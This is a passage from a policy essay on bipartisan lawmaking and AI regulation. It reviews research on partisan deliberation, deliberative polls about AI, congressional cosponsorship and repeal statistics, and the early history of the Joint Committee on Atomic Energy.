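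Other mixed networks displayed either the logos of the two parties or the political ideology of each peer. Centola told Penn Today that the improvements "vanished completely with the mere suggestion of political party". This is true of the trend but not of the size of people's errors, which the supplement to the paper also reports. The table gives the average fall in error between the first and last answers, in millions of square kilometres of ice:

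| What people saw while revising | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| No information about others | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Peers' average, no labels | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Peers' average and party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Peers' average and each peer's ideology | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Conservatives' errors shrank by almost the same amount in all three kinds of network. Only the unlabelled networks did statistically significantly better than the control groups, and only barely (a p-value of 0.05, against 0.12 for each labelled version). Liberals improved most when they could see their peers' ideology. One unlabelled group with a large error pulls down the liberals' figure of 0.26; the median is 0.35. Labels seem to have made conservatives less willing to switch from forecasting more ice to forecasting less, but people still learned.

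Another limitation of the evidence about labels is that the researchers did not randomly assign who saw them. In each of three periods, they randomly assigned people either to a control group or to one type of network. Answers at the start did not differ significantly between the conditions, which is reassuring but does not replace random assignment.

They also ran five all-conservative and five all-liberal networks without labels. Liberals did about as well in these networks as in mixed ones. In the last round, 71.3% of conservatives in all-conservative networks identified the trend correctly, compared with 88.3% of those in mixed networks. This 17-point difference is the clearest experimental evidence in favour of mixing, though it comes from five all-conservative networks and twelve mixed ones. The supplement reports no significant improvement among conservatives in their own networks,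 but their share of correct answers rose from about 59% to 71.3%. With only five networks, the exact version of the test could not have reached the usual 5% threshold even if every network had improved.

In this task, mixing helped the side that was further from the truth and did the other side no harm. On a question about AI, the side further from the truth could be either party, or both. The result also depends on how much influence each member has. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Whether seeing others' answers made a crowd more accurate depended on the combination of how concentrated influence was in a few members and how the first guesses were distributed. Everyone in Guilbeault's networks had the same number of connections, whereas the chair of a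 congressional committee has far more influence than a new member.

### Discussing policy

Discussion among political allies looks less harmless when the question is what policy to adopt. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, describes an experiment with 63 Colorado residents. People from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met in small groups with others from their own city. They discussed an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and privately recorded their opinions before and after. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group grew more alike, and the gap between the cities widened.

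The sample was small, and without mixed groups the researchers could compare participants only with their earlier selves, not with people who had talked to opponents. The finding still fits poorly with the optimistic result on partisan crowds, though the difference in tasks may explain this. Becker's participants estimated numbers that had a correct answer. The Coloradans argued face to face about policies, which had no correct answer, and someone who hears several new arguments for a position they already lean towards has some reason to hold it more firmly. Making AI policy involves both kinds of task. Policymakers have to estimate facts that nobody knows yet, such as how many jobs a system will replace, and settle questions that facts alone can't answer, such as whether its developer should pay for retraining.

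Hearing from the other side is not enough to reduce polarization. In a field experiment reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans to follow automated Twitter accounts that repeated messages from the other side's politicians and opinion leaders. Republicans who followed a liberal account became substantially more conservative, while Democrats who followed a conservative one became slightly more liberal. Participants could not question the people whose messages they read, and those people were prominent partisans whose job is partly to antagonize the other party.

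On a new subject, who speaks first may also matter a great deal. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, by Macy, Deri and colleagues, reports two experiments with 4,581 people in separate "worlds", each starting afresh. When participants could see which positions each party's supporters were taking, the parties ended up much further apart than in a control group that could not see this. Which party took which side varied between worlds, depending on the positions early participants took. Some current party divisions over AI could be accidents of this kind. If so, bringing the two parties together before positions harden would be more useful than doing it afterwards, although the experiments did not test that.

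### Mixed panels of judges

Judges are closer to legislators than online volunteers are, because they are professionals, their political leanings are known and their decisions bind people. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller studied the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998). The court hears most cases in panels of three. Cross and Tiller classified each judge by the party of the president who made the appointment and asked whether panels followed the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. (The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024.)

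When the doctrine led to a result that the panel's majority probably disliked, panels with judges from both parties followed it in 62% of cases, and one-party panels in 33%. Cross and Tiller explain the difference by arguing that the judge from the minority party acts as a whistleblower. If the majority departs from the doctrine, that judge can say so in a published dissent, which may attract the attention of a higher court, so the majority has a motive to follow the doctrine.

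The study is observational, but courts assign judges to panels roughly at random, so self-selection is much less of a problem than on Wikipedia. It covers only one court and one doctrine, and it uses who appointed the judges as a proxy for what they wanted. Following a doctrine is also not the same as reaching a good decision. Still, the study is better evidence for checking by opponents than anything from Wikipedia, because it isolates what happens when the majority is tempted to depart from the doctrine and someone on the panel would object.

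### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people answers the same questionnaire before and after discussing an issue. The political scientist James Fishkin, now at Stanford, began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first poll in Britain in 1994. Between the two questionnaires, participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in moderated groups of about ten, and question a panel of experts with opposing views. The groups do not have to reach a common decision, which removes one source of pressure to conform.

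In the best-known American example, America in One Room, 523 people met in Dallas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Bzdek's *Can deliberation save democracy?* reports that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of 26 highly partisan proposals, and that the change was statistically significant on 19 of them. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for a government-funded bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%.

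Participants changed their views most on the proposals that had most divided the parties. A little of this change would be expected anyway, since an unusually wide gap in one survey tends to be narrower in the next, but a fall of 39 points is far too large to explain this way. Some of the changes were based on facts participants learned. Republicans who worried that undocumented immigrants paid no tax learned that these immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes, and Democrats learned what the bonds would cost.

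The poll cannot isolate the effect of political mixing, because participants also got briefings, experts, moderators and time. Separating these effects would require giving the same briefings and experts to all-Republican and all-Democratic groups. It is quite possible that the Democrats would have dropped the bond after seeing its price even without Republicans in the group.

A larger poll in 2021 covered climate and energy. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), 962 people deliberated online in 104 small groups with an automated moderator, and 661 others only answered the questionnaires. This control group was a second representative sample from the same survey panel, and the organisers weighted it to make it comparable to the deliberators. The deliberators' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 propositions.

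*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* counts any convergence between the average positions of the two parties' supporters as depolarization, even if only one party moves. That is a sensible way to describe opinion, but it doesn't take into account which party was right. The gap closes when the party that was wrong adopts the correct view, which improves judgement, but it closes just as much when the party that held the correct view abandons it.

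### Deliberating about AI

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* applied the method to American AI law in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. Participants discussed proposals in Colorado's law on consumer protection and AI, which covers predictive systems that help make decisions about people, not generative AI such as chatbots. The agenda included consumer rights, the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use these systems, and AI in the workplace, health care and housing.

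These were real legislative proposals, so the event was closer to the work of a legislature than most deliberative polls are. Its small size limits what it can show about the parties. Even if the Colorado participants had divided evenly between Democrats and Republicans, with no independents, each party would have had 26 people, and one person's change of mind would have shifted a party's result by almost four points. The margin of error for each party's percentage would have been about 19 points, compared with about 10 for an evenly split national sample. In the national sample, shifts as large as those in Dallas would be distinguishable from sampling error, but a party difference of five or eight points would not.

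The subject matter also limits how far the results apply. People know roughly what it means for a landlord or an employer to turn someone down, and they can judge whether the person deserves an explanation. They might not do as well with rules for frontier AI, where even experts disagree about the size of the danger.

Earlier deliberative polls on AI have compared people by experience instead of party. *Science and Technology*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, describes a forum organised with Meta in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Participants met in 166 small groups, and each country had a control group. Participants came away with a more positive view of AI, and the attitudes of users and non-users moved closer together. Another poll with a control group covered the use of AI to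 help place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Support for AI in such decisions rose as participants learned about the cases.

In both events, more information led to more support for AI. This could be because the participants' fears were unfounded, or because the briefings described intended uses better than they described failures. Meta sells AI products and had an interest in the outcome. So did the six companies, including Microsoft and Meta, that joined a later Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab forum on AI agents in the United States and India. Their involvement does not make the results wrong, but it makes it important to know who chose the questions, because a sample balanced between the parties can still discuss an agenda that suits the host.

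### Agreement or better judgement

When Democrats and Republicans end a discussion closer together, they may have weighed the arguments, or they may have moved towards the middle to be agreeable. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing the two by checking whether discussion changes how participants rank from the strongest opponent of a proposal to its strongest supporter.

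Suppose four people rate a proposal 1, 3, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ratings then change to 3, 4, 6 and 7, in the same order. In a second group with the same initial ratings, they change to 6, 3, 7 and 4. Both groups end with the same set of ratings, so the average and variance are identical, and a measure of polarization would show the same convergence. But in the first group everyone only moves slightly towards the centre, while in the second the strongest opponent becomes a supporter and the strongest supporter becomes a mild opponent.

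Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, captures the difference. It takes every pair of people and checks whether the one who gave the higher rating before still does so afterwards. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The first group keeps all six pairs in order, so τ is 1. The second keeps three pairs in order and reverses the other three, so τ is 0. A lower τ means more "opinion mixing".

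Goyal and colleagues applied this to two forums that Stanford ran with Meta, one on the metaverse in 2022 (6,342 people) and one on generative AI in 2023 (1,529 people). Both forums randomly assigned people to deliberate or to join a control group that only took the surveys. Compared with the control group, deliberation reduced τ on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. Among deliberators, the variance fell on some questions and rose on others, whereas it consistently fell in the control groups.

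People who answered the same questionnaire twice, with no briefing or discussion, grew more alike in their answers. Researchers who compare views before and after deliberation without a control group could therefore credit deliberation with agreement that would have happened anyway. The wider literature doesn't settle whether deliberation brings people together either. The study cites a review of eighty papers, of which about half reported more polarization and half reported less.

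Opinion mixing is better evidence that people reconsidered, but it isn't evidence that they judged well, because a persuasive falsehood or a confusing briefing would also reshuffle opinions. At a third event, in 2021, 617 participants from American colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 groups. The researchers used a language model to code 6,232 of their statements. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal then moved further towards it, and the link was stronger where speakers gave better justifications. An argument's novelty to the group made no comparable difference. The event had no control group and the analysis is observational, so some groups may have both argued well and changed their minds because they had more thoughtful members. Still, the pattern looks more like persuasion by reasons than mere conformity.

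The analysis left out questions about identity and does not break the results down by party, so it cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats adopted each other's positions or whether most of the reshuffling took place within each party. That question is more important for cross-party lawmaking.

### From volunteers to legislators

Mixed groups tend to do well when members have a reason to get the answer right. The sea-ice forecasters earned money for accuracy, and Wikipedia's editors and the appeals judges could check one another's work against written rules. The Twitter users who followed an account from the opposing side had no such incentive or shared rules.

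The minority also needs protection, which matters more than its size. One judge out of three was enough to change how panels behaved, because the other two could not remove that judge or suppress a dissent. Lone editors on Wikipedia pages run by their opponents had no such protection, and many ended up banned. In Congress, members of the minority party keep their seats whatever they say, but the majority can refuse to hold votes on their amendments. A Republican who finds a flaw in a Democratic AI bill can publicise it, but may be unable to do more unless the bill needs Republican votes.

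Hiding party labels may help people read a graph, but mixed groups can work without it, since everyone knows which president appointed each judge on a mixed panel. Legislatures can't hide party labels, because every bill has a named sponsor with a party. The experiments on party influence suggest that many colleagues will react to the sponsor's party before they read the bill.

Legislators differ from the people in these studies in other ways. A deliberative poll starts with a sample of the population, most of whom have never taken a public position on the subject. Members of Congress have records, donors and primary voters, so a 39-point shift over a weekend would be far politically riskier for them than it was for the Republicans in Dallas. Poll participants can also support a proposal without working out its definitions or paying for it. Wikipedia's editors have to agree on wording, but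 an article on a contested topic will exist whether they cooperate or not. If a senator refuses to cooperate on an AI bill, there may be no bill, which some senators would prefer.

Citizens' deliberation could still influence a legislature from outside. Lukensmeyer, writing in 2026 about participatory projects in California, in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that Americans are willing to take part in well-designed deliberation and to accept the resulting decisions. Acceptance is the one test of a good rule that a group of ordinary citizens may be better placed than Congress to meet. She also found that representativeness and accountability are hard to achieve, and left open whether such projects can work for national politics.

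Congress could easily copy some of the favourable conditions. Before a hearing on AI and employment, for instance, a committee's staff could ask members and witnesses from both sides for numerical forecasts, show everyone the average without party labels, and let them revise in private. Members would risk little by revising because nobody would know who had changed their answer, although their votes on any bill would still be public.

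## Statistical studies of bipartisan lawmaking in Congress

Public records show who sponsored and cosponsored each bill in Congress, how far it advanced, and whether later Congresses amended or repealed it. Political scientists have used these records to study enactment and durability, but they are much less useful for studying effectiveness, accuracy or acceptance. All of these studies are observational, because researchers can't randomly assign lawmakers to cooperate.

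### Cosponsors and successful bills

*The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) examines every public bill that members introduced in Congress from 1973 to 2016. It uses each member's Legislative Effectiveness Score for each two-year Congress, which measures how far the member's own bills got on the way to becoming law. The score averages 1.0 and doesn't count supervising agencies, helping constituents or blocking other people's bills.

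The second number is the share of a bill's cosponsors who came from the other party, averaged across the member's bills that had cosponsors. Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, sponsored five House bills in 2013 and 2014, and two of them attracted cosponsors. Democrats were two of the five cosponsors on one bill and two of the three on the other, so Aderholt's average was (0.4 + 0.667) / 2 = 0.533. The researchers used a share because bills gain cosponsors as they advance, so a count would automatically rise with a bill's success.

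Members with a higher share got their bills further. For the House, the main estimate is

0.433 × 0.194 ≈ 0.084

The regression coefficient of 0.433 is the difference in score between a member whose cosponsors all come from the other party and a member who has none from it, other things being equal. Members rarely differ that much, so the researchers multiplied the coefficient by 0.194, the standard deviation of the share of cosponsors from the other party, which measures how much members typically vary. An increase of about 19 percentage points in that share is therefore associated with a score about 0.08 higher, or 8% of the average. The same calculation for the Senate gives 0.063, or about 6%.

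The advantage associated with cosponsors is modest. In the same House model, belonging to the majority party is associated with a score 0.785 higher, and chairing a committee with a score 2.774 higher, 33 times the figure for cosponsors. These results suggest that a committee chair would be a better sponsor for an AI bill than a junior member with many friends in the other party.

The advantage also has a limit. When Harbridge-Yong and colleagues allowed for a curved relationship, House scores varied with p, the share of a member's cosponsors from the other party, as 1.828p − 1.844p². This peaks at p = 1.828 / (2 × 1.844) = 0.496, and the Senate's peak is at 0.512, so members did best when about half of their cosponsors came from each party. Most had a smaller share from the other party. Starting from the House average, a drop of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a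 score 22% lower, while an equal rise was associated with a score only 8% higher. The pattern held for members of both the majority and the minority, and they found no sign that it weakened as the parties moved further apart.

Members who want cosponsors from the other party can start by signing its bills. When House members raised the share of their own cosponsorships that went to the other party by 10 percentage points, the share of other-party cosponsors on their bills rose by about 3 points. In the Senate it rose by more than 5. Some House members far from the political centre who gave a quarter of their cosponsorships to the other party attracted more support from it than centrists who gave none. Signing other members' bills had no detectable link of its own with effectiveness, so any benefit comes from the cosponsors it attracts in return.

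These results do not prove that cosponsors from the other party cause bills to succeed. The regressions compare members with themselves in other Congresses, so a permanent trait such as charm cannot explain the result. They also adjust for seniority, committee posts, ideology and similar factors, which cuts the House coefficient from 0.986 to 0.433. But they cannot fully adjust for what a member chooses to work on. A senator who spends one Congress on clinics for veterans and the next on abortion will probably attract more cosponsors from the other party and pass more bills in the first, even if the cosponsors persuade nobody. Members may also sign a bill because they expect it to pass. And a sponsor may have won the signatures by weakening the bill, which makes it more likely to pass but reduces its effect.

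In Vanderbilt University's *Quantifying the power of bipartisan coalitions* (2023), Harbridge-Yong pointed out that legislative inaction can suit conservatives who want to limit the size of government. Offering to cosponsor their bills will not win over libertarians who would prefer no federal AI law.

### How majority parties pass their priorities

In *Congress as Problem Solver*, Curry and Lee (2026) collected the priorities that majority party leaders had announced in their opening speeches or given bill numbers reserved for the leadership, such as H.R. 1 to H.R. 10. Of the 312 priorities they found between 1985 and 2024, 152 became law. Curry and Lee then read the history of each of these 152 to find out how the majority had succeeded.

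| Route | What the majority party did | Share of the 152 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Back down | Began with a partisan proposal, then dropped contentious parts to win minority votes | 54% |
| Seek broad support | Worked with the minority from the start | 33% |
| Logroll | Combined its own priorities with the minority's | 8% |
| Steamroll | Passed the law over strong opposition, without significant concessions | 14% |

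The shares add up to more than 100% because some laws took two routes. (The true figure for logrolls is probably 12 or 13%. Curry and Lee also write that 13% of the laws took more than one route and that over 45% accommodated the minority from the start, and neither statement fits with 8%.)

Only 14% of these laws passed without significant minority support, and that share showed no trend over four decades. On 78% of the laws, most of the minority party voted yes in at least one chamber. But the majority most often won support by backing down, rather than by drafting the bill with the minority. A minority that makes the majority drop a licensing requirement, for example, has changed the bill but may not have contributed any idea of its own. If bipartisanship helps by widening the search for remedies, the benefit should come mainly from the third of laws on which the parties worked together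 from the start.

The filibuster also explains much of the pattern, since few majorities hold 60 Senate seats. Curry and Lee list seven steamrolls since 2009, and in six of them the majority relied at least partly on procedures that avoid the filibuster. The exception was the Dodd–Frank banking law of 2010, which passed when Democrats held 59 Senate seats and a few Republicans joined them. If the Senate abolished the filibuster, the share of steamrolls could rise quickly.

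More than half of the priorities never became law. Howell, Adler and colleagues found in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* that Congress passed fewer landmark laws when the parties split control of the government. In Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation, make higher-stakes laws likelier*, the political scientist Clare Brock describes long periods of inaction interrupted by "moments of enormous volatility". Curry and Lee reply that Congress now passes fewer but much longer laws, and that the total number of pages has not fallen. But page counts are a poor guide to whether Congress has dealt with a particular problem, because a spending act can run to thousands of pages without mentioning AI.

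### Negotiated laws and party-line laws

Curry and Lee illustrate how negotiation works with Congress's response to the COVID pandemic. In March 2020 Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, proposed about $1 trillion in aid to businesses, households and the health sector. Democrats wanted higher unemployment payments and more money for hospitals and states. The parties mostly included both lists, and the resulting CARES Act cost $2.2 trillion. In December each party instead dropped a demand. Democrats gave up new aid to state governments, Republicans gave up protection from pandemic lawsuits, and the rest passed.

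The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 also depended on leaving out divisive issues. It clarified how Congress counts presidential electoral votes, after Trump had tried to exploit ambiguities in an 1887 law to overturn the 2020 election. A group of 16 senators, led by the Democrat Joe Manchin and the Republican Susan Collins, kept the bill separate from disputes over voting rights and campaign finance. House Democrats thought the Senate draft too weak and wrote a broader bill, which won only ten Republican votes. Senate negotiators then consulted legal scholars and practitioners and revised their text to meet some of the Democrats' objections, for instance by stating more clearly how courts could review a governor's decision. These objections made the law more precise, which is consistent with the argument for checking by opponents.

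Lawmakers could likewise expand an AI bill to include each side's priorities, such as child-safety rules, testing requirements and preemption, or remove the contentious parts and leave little more than a reporting duty. Either version might pass with a large majority, but the two would regulate very different things.

Curry and Lee contrast these cases with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which Democrats passed through budget reconciliation without Republican votes. It created tax credits for wind and solar power, clean hydrogen, electric vehicles and efficient homes, and it raised taxes on the wealthiest businesses and individuals. In 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act without Democratic votes (the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from this bill). The act ended or phased out many of the credits after companies and consumers had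 committed billions of dollars in reliance on them. Some Republicans, including Senator John Curtis of Utah, worried about the effect on businesses and obtained a slower phase-out for some credits. Democrats now want to reverse parts of the 2025 law.

Curry and Lee suggest that the credits might have been safer if Republicans had helped to design them. That is plausible, but Republicans might have insisted on removing most of them, which would have left less to repeal but also less investment in clean energy. Party-line laws are also not always repealed. The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health-insurance law of 2010, had no Republican support, and Republicans campaigned against it for years. When they controlled Congress and the presidency in 2017, they cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero but failed to repeal the law.

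Curry and Lee also warn that broad agreement "is no guarantee that a policy is well designed or effective". They judge Congress mainly by its procedures because the results of a policy can take decades to appear and people disagree about how to value them. The Legislative Effectiveness Score does not measure policy results, so a law that fails can raise its sponsor's score as much as an equally prominent law that works.

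### When Congress repeals laws

Researchers study which laws last using survival analysis, a method that epidemiologists also use to study how long patients live with a disease. The main difficulty is that many laws are still in force when a study ends. A law from 2008 that was still in force in 2012 had lasted at least four years, but its final lifespan was unknown. Leaving such laws out, or treating 2012 as their end, would underestimate how long laws last.

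Survival analysis measures the share of laws in force at the start of each period that Congress repeals during that period. Suppose Congress passes 100 laws, then repeals 10 in the first two years and 9 of the remaining 90 in the next two. The risk of repeal for a surviving law, which statisticians call the hazard, is 10% in both periods. Researchers can then estimate how the hazard changes with political conditions. A condition that lowers the hazard by a quarter would reduce it from 10% to 7.5%.

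*Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) catalogues 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per Congress. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority, and each condition strengthened the effect of the other. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, the model implies that a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity roughly tripled the probability of repeal for the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995. Greater unity made no difference for a majority that had already controlled both chambers for a decade.

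By this account, the Democrats who take over in January 2027 are not especially likely to repeal much, even apart from Trump's veto, because they last controlled both chambers only four years earlier.

Ragusa adds in *Undoing Past Policies* that the risk of repeal is highest in a law's first ten years. After that, companies and citizens depend on the law and will fight to keep it. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. How long a law lasts is therefore a limited test of its quality, since a united new majority can repeal a good law and well-organised beneficiaries can keep a bad one in place.

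The approach has had mixed success at forecasting. Before the Republican Congress of 2025 met, Ragusa thought the Inflation Reduction Act had a good chance of surviving, partly because 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal its energy credits prematurely. The act survived as a whole, but many of the credits did not. Ragusa had warned that Congress can undo a policy without formally repealing it, for example by amending the law or withholding money. Losing a tax credit in this way affects a company that built a factory because of it much as repeal would.

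### Broad support and divided government

Maltzman and Shipan's (2008) study of amendments, *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, is less favorable to bipartisanship. It found that laws passed by diverse political coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones. They argue that a unified coalition can entrench its preferred policy and protect it against later changes. In their data, laws were less durable when they passed under divided government, in which no single party controls the presidency and both chambers, or when the House and the Senate were ideologically further apart.

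This finding concerns who held power when a law passed, which is a different matter from how many members of each party voted for it. Four combinations are possible:

| | One party controls the government | The parties share control |
|---|---|---|
| Broad support from both parties | Electoral Count Reform Act (2022) | CARES Act (2020) |
| Support from one party only | Inflation Reduction Act (2022) | Almost impossible, because the other party can block the law |

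Maltzman and Shipan's result about divided government is a comparison between the table's columns, while the claim that bipartisan laws last longer is about the difference between its rows. Since the bottom right cell is almost empty, the fair way to test that claim is to compare the two kinds of law within the left-hand column.

Shipan's report on a later project, published by the grants database Grantome, helps to separate the two effects. Laws in the study lasted longer when they passed under unified government, and also when they were less divisive and less complex. If both findings are right, the law most likely to last is one that the majority could have passed alone but that the minority also supported. Such agreement may be more genuine, because parties that share control may settle for wording that each can accept for now but hopes to rewrite after the next election.

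Any AI law that the new Democratic Congress and Trump agree on will have support from both parties, but Congress has tended to amend laws passed under divided government sooner than those passed under unified government.

LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), Ragusa's summary of a study of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006, reports that laws passed under divided government were less likely to be repealed, though the difference emerged only over a long period. The study counted a law as repealed if Congress removed even one provision, so a long law could count as repealed even if almost all of it remained in force. This result is compatible with the earlier one if Congress often adjusts laws from divided government but seldom abolishes parts of them. Divided government in a later Congress also lowered the hazard of repeal by 25%, so even a party-line law gains some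 protection when its opponents win only part of the government.

During the debate over the Affordable Care Act, Senator Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, argued that a bipartisan law would be "more durable" and its mistakes easier to fix. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan called this plausible but saw no empirical evidence for it, even though the leading study had found that laws with smaller coalitions were less durable. Later research has not settled the question.

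Some laws with cross-party support have not lasted. Prohibition, the ban on alcohol that took effect after 1919, lasted only until 1933, though Mayhew and Yan (2025) describe it in *Intensity, Geography, and Time* as nonpartisan in origin. A Democratic Congress and a Republican president, Ronald Reagan, created a new health benefit in the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, but Congress repealed it a year later, as Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* recounts. The Affordable Care Act, passed on a party-line vote, has outlasted both. Support in Congress evidently does little to protect a law if the public will not comply with it or pay for it.

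How Congress prepares a law may matter more than the final vote. *The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation, traces all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. The provisions that lasted had usually been deliberated at length, gone through several committees, and come to a vote before the last moments of a session. Lasting laws also tended to leave out unrelated provisions and to reach the floor under rules that allowed amendments. An AI provision that leaders attach to a must-pass defence or spending bill in December would lack most of these features, even if many members of both parties voted for the bill.

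### Whether AI law should last

Maltzman and Shipan point out in their project summary on Grantome that people who expect Congress to repeal or revise a law have less reason to invest in complying with it. An AI company that expects a testing requirement to disappear after the next election may hire consultants for two years instead of building a permanent testing team. The experience of companies that relied on the Inflation Reduction Act's credits lasting has given others a reason to be cautious.

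But a law can also last because Congress is unable to update it. Merrill (2018) argues in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* that political polarization has made major statutes such as the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 harder to amend. When Congress cannot amend an old law, courts and agencies have to adapt it through interpretation. They can stretch a vague standard to fit a new technology, but they have much less room with a precise rule. If a law defines frontier AI by the amount of computing power used in training, and developers then learn to build equally capable models with less, the most dangerous models may fall outside the law, and a judge cannot simply change the threshold to cover them.

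Policies can also become hard to remove by strengthening their own supporters. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment and ask when it becomes a problem for democracy. A licensing system for AI might create a profession of auditors and favour the large companies that can afford them. The auditors and companies would then lobby to keep the system whether or not it reduced danger.

For AI laws, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the purpose survives than whether the wording does. Lowering an outdated computing threshold keeps a law working, while abolishing the duty to report accidents ends it. A study that counts every amendment as a failure would treat these changes alike. Shipan's project suggests a better way to tell them apart, by checking whether the votes for an amendment came from the law's original supporters or its opponents.

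A change with bipartisan support can still undermine a programme's purpose. Patashnik (2020), in *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration*, gives the example of Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a welfare programme that Congress replaced in 1996 with votes from both parties. Spending under the old programme rose automatically when more families needed help. Its replacement gives states fixed grants, and Patashnik argues that this made support for the poorest slower and less reliable in the COVID recession. An AI safety requirement might also seem dispensable for years and then prove valuable in a crisis.

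Expiry dates can make Congress review a law without making the parties cooperate. Many of the tax cuts that Republicans passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. The deadline made Congress act, and Republicans extended the cuts on their own in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. If the parties had deadlocked, the cuts would have lapsed. Opponents of an AI safety law with an expiry date could likewise end it by blocking its renewal.

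A safer arrangement would put the lasting duties in the statute, including who must report an accident and to whom, and let an agency revise the technical thresholds. Congress would need to set deadlines for those revisions that courts can enforce. Otherwise a president who disliked the law could leave it in force but let its thresholds go out of date.

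## Four earlier cases of technology governance

Voting records rarely show effectiveness, accuracy or acceptance, which are easier to judge from the history of particular cases. The first two cases are institutions that Congress created in 1946 and 1972 to deal with new technology, with guaranteed seats for both parties. The third is a later fight among regulators, along party lines, over access to the internet. The fourth is online sex trafficking, on which the parties agreed almost completely.

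### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Congress had to decide who would control a secret technology that few of its members understood. The Truman administration first backed a War Department bill that would have given the military a dominant role. Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, won the support of Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, for a special Senate committee to look at alternatives. After months of hearings, the committee unanimously recommended civilian control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the programme and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both chambers, to oversee it.

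According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, this was one of the most powerful committees Congress has ever had. Each chamber supplied nine members, with no more than five from one party, so the majority could hold at most ten of the 18 seats. Every bill on atomic energy in either chamber went to the joint committee. The law obliged the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", and it employed about 20 staff when most committees could have ten. From 1951 the commission also had to submit certain decisions, such as sharing restricted data with another country, and wait 30 days in case Congress objected. (The Supreme Court ruled vetoes of this kind unconstitutional in 1983.)

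Members could join without giving up a seat on another committee, so turnover was low and many came to know the subject well. They also had information that their colleagues lacked. Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years but learned how many atomic weapons the country had, and where it kept them, only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

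The joint committee's members tried to present Congress with a single text. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican, said in 1960 that they published separate views only when they disagreed fairly fundamentally on philosophy. This method was very effective at passing bills. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the annual bills authorising the commission's work needed a formal conference between the House and the Senate, and even then all the conferees came from the joint committee. When the committee's members were united, Congress almost always followed them, even against the president.

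One scholar credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the nuclear submarine Nautilus from hostile admirals, and with almost all of the country's progress in civilian atomic power. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought ordinary committees would have spent substantially less and left the technology considerably less advanced. These results are impressive if the aim was to build things quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether the committee noticed the dangers.

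The parties did disagree about atomic power, but mainly about who should build the reactors. Democrats on the committee wanted the government to build them, and in 1956 Congress narrowly rejected a proposal by two of these Democrats for six pilot plants. The commission, under the Republican appointee Lewis Strauss, preferred to leave construction to private companies. Both sides wanted rapid growth. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker 2000), an official history, describes a broad consensus by 1954 that civilian nuclear energy was a vital goal. The Atomic Energy Act of that year required the commission to promote the industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Walker judges that these duties were in many respects incompatible, and that the commission gradually damaged confidence in its safety work by giving priority to weapons and promotion.

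The conflict became public in 1956 in a dispute over a fast breeder reactor, a more complex and less familiar design than its rivals. A group of utilities applied to build it on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure that the reactor would be safe there. The commission granted a construction permit anyway, which it could do because its rules let builders start before they had answered every safety question.

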